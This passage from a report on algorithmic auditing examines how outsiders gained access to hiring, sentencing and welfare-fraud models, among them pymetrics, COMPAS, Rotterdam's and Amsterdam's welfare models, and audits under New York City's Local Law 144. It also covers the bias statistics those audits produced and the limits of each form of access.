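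Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group of past players of its games, typically more than 10,000, who had reported their race and sex. Wilson and colleagues could not directly check whether this group resembled later applicants for a particular job. Their audit also excluded the company's own checks on models already in use. They had unusually deep access to the code, but they did not use it to find out what happened to real applicants.

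### An analysis of the pymetrics records

Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, had records of real applicants but no access to the code. They received records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions from pymetrics, under an agreement that provided for no payment.

The overall impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants agrees with the company's own earlier analysis. Of the 772 individual positions with enough data on race to test, 82 (10.62%) showed adverse impact, meaning they failed both the four-fifths rule and the significance test. Those 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants.

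Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the 26% as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was 30.70%.

For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.74% of the group's applications. If the tool had recommended both groups in the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

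Wilson and colleagues agreed not to examine combinations of race and sex in their code audit, because the regulator's categories do not include them. Bommasani and colleagues used the records to examine these combinations and found that 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

### Why the overall ratio looked fine

Stanford HAI explains the difference with an example of warehouse and finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of job:

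| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 500 (50%) | 620 (62%) | 0.81 |
| Finance | 450 (45%) | 320 (32%) | 0.71 |
| Total | 950 (47.5%) | 940 (47%) | 0.99 |

The models recommend Group B applicants more often than other applicants for warehouse jobs and less often for finance jobs, and the two gaps almost cancel out. An auditor who saw only the totals would find no disparity, even though the finance model fails the four-fifths rule. The extra warehouse recommendations don't help applicants who wanted the finance job.

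Pooling can also produce a disparity that no single job has. Suppose a warehouse model recommends 60% of applicants from both groups and a finance model recommends 20% from both. If 80% of group A applies to the warehouse, 80% of group B applies to finance, and the rest of each group applies to the other job, the overall rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B, a ratio of 0.54.

Averaging the ratios of the individual positions at pymetrics would not have revealed the problem, because the result for Black applicants is 0.84, still above the four-fifths threshold. Grouping positions by occupation also hid almost all of the problem, except in architecture and engineering. US guidelines already apply to each job separately, although New York City's example calculation appears to pool applicants across employers.

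The code audit missed the disparities for a different reason. It checked that models passed the four-fifths rule on the reference group, while the later study applied the same rule to actual applicants. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, so the two findings don't contradict each other. The models that failed also may not have included any of the seven that were audited.

Splitting the data by position makes the samples smaller, so some real disparities will go undetected. Black applicants who reported their race made up 3.6% of all applicants, so a position of average size would have about 86 of them and about 340 white applicants. If a model recommended 55% of the white applicants and 44% of the Black applicants, exactly at the four-fifths threshold, z would be about 1.8, just short of statistical significance.

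Testing hundreds of positions creates the opposite risk of false alarms, because some positions will fail by chance. Before any adjustment, 136 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms. This left the 82 positions. A regulator choosing where to investigate might reasonably start from the list of 136.

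### Running applicants through 495 models

Because Pymetrics' models always give the same score for the same gameplay, the company could run the researchers' random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants never sought. The company's systems had changed over the years, so only 939 applicants had usable results.

Each of the 939 applicants was recommended by at least 52 of the models, or about 11%. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search, in which they limited each applicant to models that had screened someone with an overlapping application history, about 145 models on average. Applicants then needed to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

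The researchers got all this without direct access to a model, but they relied on pymetrics to run the right ones. An auditor in the same position could check that it had by including jobs that the sampled people had applied for and comparing the new scores with those on file.

### What the records leave open

About 60% of applicants did not report their race, which left many positions with too few applicants of known race to test. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the harm. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the rates could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race tend to score differently from those who don't.

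The data end in December 2022, a few months after Harver acquired pymetrics, so the results may not apply to the vendor's current models. They also may not apply to tools that read résumés instead of scoring games. The researchers had no measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, and they didn't know whom the employers hired. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver did not respond to a request for comment.

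The study also did not identify the cause. An employer may have trained the model on an unrepresentative set of current employees, or the reference group used in the bias test may have differed from the real applicants. An auditor with both teams' access could tell these apart more easily by running the model for one of the 82 positions on both the reference group and the real applicants. A ratio of 0.9 for the reference group and 0.7 for the applicants would suggest a mismatch between the groups. If both ratios were 0.7, the bias test had probably failed or been skipped. The auditor could then retrain the model on a different set of employees and see whether the gap narrowed.

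### The least access for each question

| Audit question | Least access that answers it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool recommend one group less often? | Totals by group and position | The auditor has to trust the totals unless they can check individual records |
| Do the same people face rejection everywhere? | Records that follow each applicant across employers | Covers only the jobs people applied for |
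| How would the tool have judged people for other jobs? | Records plus black-box queries, which the vendor can run | The auditor needs a way to check that the vendor ran the right models |
| Does changing one detail change the result? | Black-box access | Shows the effect for the cases tested, not the reason for it |
| Does a new tool treat groups differently? | Black-box access with realistic inputs | Can miss rare failures, which white-box access makes easier to find |
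| Does the vendor test for bias as it says it does? | Source code, documentation and a sample of finished models | Does not show how the models treat real applicants |
| What caused a disparity? | Training data and documentation, usually with the model itself | May still leave more than one possible cause |
| Did a fix work for past applicants? | Records plus black-box access to the old and new versions | Future applicants may differ |
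| Will a fix hold for inputs nobody has tested? | White-box access, for the strongest evidence | No form of access gives a guarantee |
| Do the people it recommends do the job better? | Records linked to later job performance | Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed |

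## What has outside access to sentencing and welfare models shown?

Pymetrics chose to give researchers access, but courts and welfare agencies rarely do. Most of what outsiders know about sanctioning models therefore comes from open-records requests, and each request has produced different material. A Florida sheriff released scores without the formula used to calculate them. Rotterdam released its model, but not the results of its fraud investigations.

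### COMPAS: scores without the formula

COMPAS, a tool built by the vendor Northpointe, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses answers to 137 questions, given by defendants or taken by staff from criminal records. In 2016 the US news organization ProPublica tested it for racial bias. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters picked Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public court and jail records. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

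COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything from 5 up as a higher-risk score. They then looked at 7,214 people over two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |

The false positive rate, the share of defendants with no new arrest who had a higher-risk score, was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

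Northpointe disputed the analysis and said its scores were equally accurate for both groups. The same table supports that claim fairly well. Among people with a higher-risk score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

Both statements can hold because the groups had different arrest rates: 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had a new arrest. Call that share $p$. Let $v$ be the share of higher-risk scores that proved right, and $t$ the share of people with a new arrest who had a higher-risk score. In a group of $N$ people, the tool correctly flags $Npt$. For every correct flag there are $(1-v)/v$ wrong ones, all among the $N(1-p)$ people with no new arrest. The false positive rate is therefore

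$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times t$$

If, in both groups, 60% of the defendants COMPAS flagged had later been arrested ($v$) and 60% of those later arrested had been flagged ($t$), the false positive rate would have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A useful tool can equalize all three measures only if the groups have the same arrest rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

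More access would not settle which measure matters most. A judge may want a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. The data also record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing.

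ProPublica published its data, so other people could check its work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many people with a new arrest when processing the two-year data. This made reoffending look more common than it was but left the false positive rates largely unchanged.

The records were less useful for working out how COMPAS calculates a score. Controlling for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, ProPublica estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to reconstruct part of the formula from public data. It concluded that age affected the score differently from how Northpointe had described, and that after correcting for this, the score did not necessarily depend on race. Northpointe could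 have resolved the matter by publishing the formula. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company disclosed some of the factors, such as education and employment, but called the calculations proprietary.

The reconstruction also suggested that COMPAS scores may often be calculated incorrectly. Defendants cannot check their scores without the formula, but in *State v. Loomis* (2016) Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider the scores.

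### PATTERN: a review required by statute

The PATTERN tool estimates whether people in US federal prisons will reoffend after release, and a low risk level can help a prisoner get out earlier. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review, validate and publicly release the tool every year, so no one needed an open-records request to get it reviewed.

The department released PATTERN in July 2019. Its research agency, the National Institute of Justice (2021), published the first review in January 2021 and reported discrepancies in some of the measures that the developers had used to build the tool. According to the institute's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), consultants and Bureau of Prisons researchers corrected the data, re-estimated the statistical models and produced version 1.3, with new weights and points for each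 item.

The new version scored between 0.75 and 0.79 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means that it gives a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not 75 to 79% of the time. A tool built on faulty data can still rank people reasonably well, so an auditor who saw only scores and later arrests might have missed the original error. Finding it required the data behind the tool. The review also published the weights and points, so a prisoner's lawyer can use them to check a score. Defendants scored by COMPAS cannot check their scores this way.

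The reviewers are only partly independent, because the Justice Department both runs the federal prisons and hires the consultants. The reviews have not been strictly annual. The National Institute of Justice lists two reports from 2021, one from 2023 and a fourth from 2024. The consultants have, however, opened their work to other academics by publishing *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), an analysis of the tool, in a criminology journal.

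The Act also requires testing whether the tool is neutral across racial and ethnic groups. Without this requirement, an agency can write a bias test and not use it, as Rotterdam did.

### Rotterdam: journalists run the model

Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether its welfare-fraud model gave high scores to some groups more often than others. The city confirmed that it had not used the script. Journalists were later able to run similar checks because they had obtained the model.

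Lighthouse Reports (2023) and its partners made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that Rotterdam first sent the source code and, over the following year, the model file. The city refused to send the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with a chart of each variable. The code behind the charts contained the individual records, though without names. The city said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the records.

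The model combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so nobody could read off the effect of a single answer. To measure the effect of sex, the journalists made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the original data, but almost 0.02 higher when only sex changed. Comparing the original scores would have missed about half the effect, because other differences between the men and women partly offset it.

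Language had a larger effect. People were 2.22 times as likely to be in the high-risk group when their Dutch was poor as when it was good. When the journalists changed several traits at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high-risk score as a single Dutch man.

The training data also showed a likely source of error. Age influenced the scores more than any other variable, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of claimants would have included about 880, so the model had very little evidence for scoring young people this way.

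Rotterdam did not disclose which people in the data had broken the rules, so the journalists could not calculate error rates as ProPublica had. If young claimants broke the rules more often, their higher scores might partly reflect that. About half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with about 21% of claimants the city checked at random, so the ratios might also differ in the wider welfare population.

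An internal evaluation found that the model was 50% better than random selection. If 21% is the right baseline for random selection, about 32% of the people the model flagged had broken a rule.

The city accepted the findings on bias and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the model's variables four times before it stopped using the model, and now considered the language variables an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

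### Sweden: results without the model

In Sweden, journalists at Lighthouse Reports first asked the Social Insurance Agency about its risk-scoring models in October 2021, and the agency refused their requests for three years. At one point, it said that figures they had requested were confidential, although it had already published them in its annual reports.

The agency had refused to provide the data, but its supervisor, which had studied one of the models in 2018, eventually released the dataset behind its report. The dataset covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017 over claims for temporary parental allowance, which pays parents who stay home with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

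The random group showed how often different parents made mistakes when no model had chosen them. Women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among parents who had made no mistake, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged, and people with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as people with a Swedish one. The risk to any one parent was small, because the model selected only about 0.5% of the 977,730 applicants.

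As with COMPAS, the direction of the bias depended on the measure. When the model selected someone with a foreign background, it was right 1.2 times as often as when it selected someone with a Swedish background. The agency could use that figure to defend the model, but it would not help the parents who were investigated needlessly.

The journalists also obtained, under freedom-of-information law, a document describing the agency's own test for equal treatment. A group passes the first step unless its share of the people selected is very different from its share of the random sample, for example double or half. The journalists calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass.

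The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It replied that being selected was not a disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision, and that disclosing more could help people cheat. It withheld the code, the input variables and all newer data. Because the released records listed sex and foreign background in separate tables, the journalists could not study women with a foreign background as a group.

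In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons. The agency withdrew the model that summer, and in November IMY closed the case because the use it had meant to examine had ended (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency also said it had no plans to bring the model back, partly because it now received absence data from employers.

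### Amsterdam: access before launch

Amsterdam was far more open about Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. When Lighthouse Reports asked for material in January 2023, while the model was still in development, the city complied immediately and shared the code, documentation and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual results, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and sent back totals. The journalists had to place some trust in the city. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

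The city had also consulted outsiders before it tried the model on live applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but a council of benefit recipients and advocates did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 called for the whole experiment to stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

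The city first tested the model on past applications, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, even though the model's 15 inputs did not include nationality. The city also checked its human caseworkers, who were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among applicants who had not needed investigation. Most of the nationality gap disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

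From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had built Smart Check to reduce the number of investigations, but the number mostly rose, and the model was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

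The journalists could not determine why the bias had reversed, even with the code and several versions of the model. The reversal appeared only in results from live use, not in earlier tests, so an audit before launch would not have been enough to detect it.

### France and Britain

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores people on a much larger scale. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that the agency calculates more than 13 million scores a month from the data of more than 32 million people. La Quadrature and 14 other organizations challenged the system in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more joined in January 2026.

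CNAF had refused to release the source code of the model it was then using. On 15 January 2026 it published the code of a new model, which it had begun using that month. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the release as part of an effort to combine effective checks with transparency and ethics.

The published code includes a coefficient for each variable, which anyone can convert into an odds ratio by raising $e$ to that power. A coefficient of 0.4, for example, gives about 1.5, so the trait multiplies the odds behind the score by 1.5 if everything else stays the same. An outsider can therefore see which traits make a benefit claimant look riskier without running the model. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief in the court case against CNAF, argues that some of these variables amount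 to direct discrimination. CNAF replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. The challengers answer that using a fact to calculate a payment is different from using it to decide whom to investigate.

The claimants relied on an internal CNAF study of everyone on benefits in 2024 to show how many people from each group end up with high scores, because the coefficients do not show this. People receiving the minimum income, housing benefit or an allowance for disabled children were over-represented in the top 5% of scores under both the old and new models. CNAF had given the study to its ethics committee, which includes some of the organizations suing CNAF.

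CNAF now disputes the reliability of its own study. It also says its targeting naturally falls more on low-income households and random checks would only shift the burden to other people. The study does have a gap, because most households in the top 5% probably never faced a score-based check. In 2021 these checks reached about 1.9% of households. The claimants think the same groups would be over-represented among the households checked. That seems likely, but only records of the checks could confirm it.

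France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, also criticizes the use of such models in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026). It objects that the models lead to excessive checks on some groups, and that agencies justify the differences in treatment poorly and do not properly evaluate the effects.

The most useful disclosure in Britain has been the Department for Work and Pensions' internal February 2024 assessment of a model that vets Universal Credit payments. Computer Weekly reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the document. The assessment found statistically significant disparities, both in whom the model referred and in the outcomes, for every protected characteristic analysed, including age, disability and nationality.

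### How much depended on luck

Records were enough to find unequal error rates in Florida and Sweden, and totals were enough in Amsterdam. Isolating the effect of one trait required the model itself in Rotterdam and the model's coefficients in France. None of the journalists or campaigners had both a working model and individual outcomes. Those in Amsterdam came closest. Their tests were run on data they could not see, an approach that could work elsewhere.

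PATTERN was the only case in which a statute guaranteed regular review. Elsewhere, access often depended on chance. Outsiders got the Swedish data because a second public body held a copy and was willing to release it. In Rotterdam the journalists got the training data by accident, and in France the claimants happened to sit on the committee that received the key study.

*It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how agencies in the United States usually respond to requests for information about their algorithms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, asked agencies about a fraud-scoring tool sold by the company Pondera. Many never answered. Some sent contracts that required tests of the tool's accuracy, but agencies resisted sharing the results, calling them proprietary or confidential. In Michigan, a system with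 a 93% error rate wrongly denied tens of thousands of people unemployment benefits. More than 30 legislators sponsored a bill in 2021 to have an independent expert audit the system's code, but the bill never got out of committee.

Even when requests succeeded, the results often came too late. Rotterdam had stopped using its model almost two years before the journalists published their findings, and the Swedish data were seven years old. Withdrawing a model can also end scrutiny of it, as when the Swedish regulator closed its case. In France, CNAF published its new model but not the one it had used until January 2026, which La Quadrature was still requesting when it filed its brief. People investigated under an old model may still be repaying money or contesting a penalty, so a right of access should continue after the model is withdrawn.

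## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring tools?

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. At the time, no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms. Four evaluations have since criticized how the law worked in practice.

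### What employers have to do

The law covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, an employer that rejects everyone a games-based test does not recommend needs an audit, but one that gives the same test's recommendation and a résumé review equal weight does not. A scoring formula is also exempt if a person chose all its inputs and weights.

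The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool. During the audit, they also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, who needs no licence.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor instead uses a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The department's rule includes an invented example of a tool that scores "culture fit". In it, 12 of 16 Hispanic men (75%) and 3 of 12 Asian women (25%) score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, although other discrimination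 laws would still apply.

Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary must give the source of the data, the figures for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer does not have to send the summary to the city.

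At least ten business days before using a tool, employers must tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but under the rule employers do not have to provide one. Some summaries of the law nonetheless call this a right to opt out. Applicants can also ask what type of data the tool collects, where it comes from and how long the employer keeps it, but the law does not entitle them to see their own scores.

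A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, with each day of use counting separately.

### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job applicant might. They searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers counted 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied when asked. They found notices to applicants at 13 employers, and only 11 employers had both a report and a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had an audit report.

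The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The students found no audit for 95% of the employers, but some of these employers may not have broken the law. An employer may not use a hiring tool, or may use one that it considers exempt. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has hidden, or posted somewhere the students did not look. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count published audits, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law requires to have one.

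The researchers also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Many may be right, given how narrow the rule is. During the department's consultation, civil society groups often asked it to drop the "substantially assist" test, while industry wanted to keep it. The test stayed, so employers judge for themselves how much weight they give a tool. To fix this failure of scope, Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

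Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense, because an impact ratio below 0.8 gives a plaintiff evidence of discrimination, while Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day). Federal regulators have since lost interest in such cases, but applicants can still sue.

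This may help explain why the published results looked so good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios under 0.8 before the study began. It did not reply to the researchers, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool.

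### What the auditor gets to see

Local Law 144 puts a duty on the employer but gives the auditor no right of access to the model, its code, its training data or individual records. The audit must normally use "historical data", meaning data from the tool's actual use, so somebody has to supply enough past results to calculate the rates. This is a limited form of records access, since totals for each group would be enough.

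An audit can use data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution. An employer that supplies data on 200 applicants to a pool of 20,000 contributes only 1% of the data, so its own results could be far worse than the published ratio. The 2026 pymetrics study shows how much the results behind a pooled figure can vary.

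The law requires the employer to get an audit, but the vendor often has the data needed for it. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. One said that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles and that the auditors had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. Some clients shared little data at first and gave full access only after early results pointed to a problem.

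An auditor who depends on others for data may also have trouble checking that it is complete. One interviewee said the city gave so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others described filling gaps by guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which Groves and colleagues say the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female, which makes the audit's sex comparison meaningless.

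Auditors have a commercial reason to want easier access, and 16 interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but the published audits contain similar ones. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of the reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. The rule allows test data when there are too few past results for a statistically significant audit, but does not specify how to produce it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores did not measure how the tool treats people. A right to submit realistic applications to the tool would have let the auditor measure the scores it actually gives.

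### What the required numbers leave out

Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found nine ratios that low out of 386. The two findings are compatible because the reports in the Wright study had about 30 ratios each, and an audit can have one low ratio even if nearly all the others are high. Gerchick and colleagues also covered more audits over a longer period.

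As with the pymetrics records, missing demographic data makes the ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. The rule tells auditors to count these people but leave them out of the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If a tool selected $s$ of the $n$ applicants known to belong to a group, and $x$ more applicants of unknown background also belong to it, the group's true selection rate lies between

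$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper one assumes that it selected them all. In another of the department's invented examples, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, and 250 people are of unknown race or sex. If the white selection rate stays at 51.7%, the impact ratio for Black applicants could vary as follows:

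| Black applicants among the 250 | Lowest impact ratio | Highest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown people left out, as the rule requires | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 38, the same share as among known applicants | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| All 250 | 0.51 | 1.27 |

The last row is an unlikely extreme, but even the middle row includes values that fail the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. Access to the model would not provide the missing information. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the city does not require.

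The scoring rate has a different weakness, because employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The official impact ratio is 1.00, so the published audit would show no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

Auditors can also omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for small groups are unreliable, but Wright and colleagues found that 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Applicants from those groups therefore learn little from the audits.

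Readers often could not tell which employer or job the numbers described. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rule allows pooled data, which may explain the overlap, but an applicant to JetBlue would not know how much of the audit was about JetBlue.

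### Enforcement

The department relied on complaints to find violations. Applicants are poorly placed to complain because they rarely know whether an employer used a tool or how much weight the employer gave the score. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the main findings. State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 audits published by employers and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same audits and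 found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. These were failures of enforcement, since the audits in which the state auditors found potential violations were already public.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could help with null compliance, because they may show whether an employer that claims to be exempt actually bases its decisions on the score.

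The city has shown more interest in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The warning concerns enforcement in general, so it does not show that employers now face penalties over hiring audits. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how automated tools affect employees. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city is working on a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers. A study and tougher enforcement would not by themselves give auditors more access.

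### Was it better than no law?

One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones. The comparison has some merit. No law had previously required such audits, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits by 11 auditors, posted by 31 organizations. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is that employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One company told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Another interviewee said that the audits had given clients' staff a document to discuss and a sense that they could have a say in how the company used AI.

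The market for audits offers weaker protection, because employers choose and pay the auditors and have little reason to buy a thorough audit that can expose them to lawsuits. Two interviewees said that other AI consulting paid better than the audits. For some early audits, a company used another of its own departments as the auditor and treated it as independent.

The public record is more valuable, since researchers could not have found the flaws in the audits without it. But it reveals little about hiring tools in general, because employers largely decide which results appear. Changes over time are also hard to track. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The record cannot show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

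A central register would fix part of this problem at low cost. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city keep every version online. The city could also require employers that use a scoring tool but consider themselves exempt to file a short explanation, rather than disclose nothing. It could then check those explanations.

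If auditors had been entitled to see the vendor's full records and query the tool, they could have tested realistic applications instead of making up scores, and calculated each employer's results separately. But the 23 employers that said the law did not apply to them would still have had no reason to hire an auditor.

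## What do documentation duties reveal, and to whom?

Documentation duties are the lightest form of access. They require a vendor to record how it built and tested a model and to show those records to certain readers, but they don't let anyone else run the model. The fullest example is the EU's AI Act, which requires vendors of "high-risk" models to keep a detailed technical file. Employers, regulators and the public can each see different parts of the information. The Act calls vendors "providers", and a city that builds its own model has the same duties.

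### Which models count as high-risk

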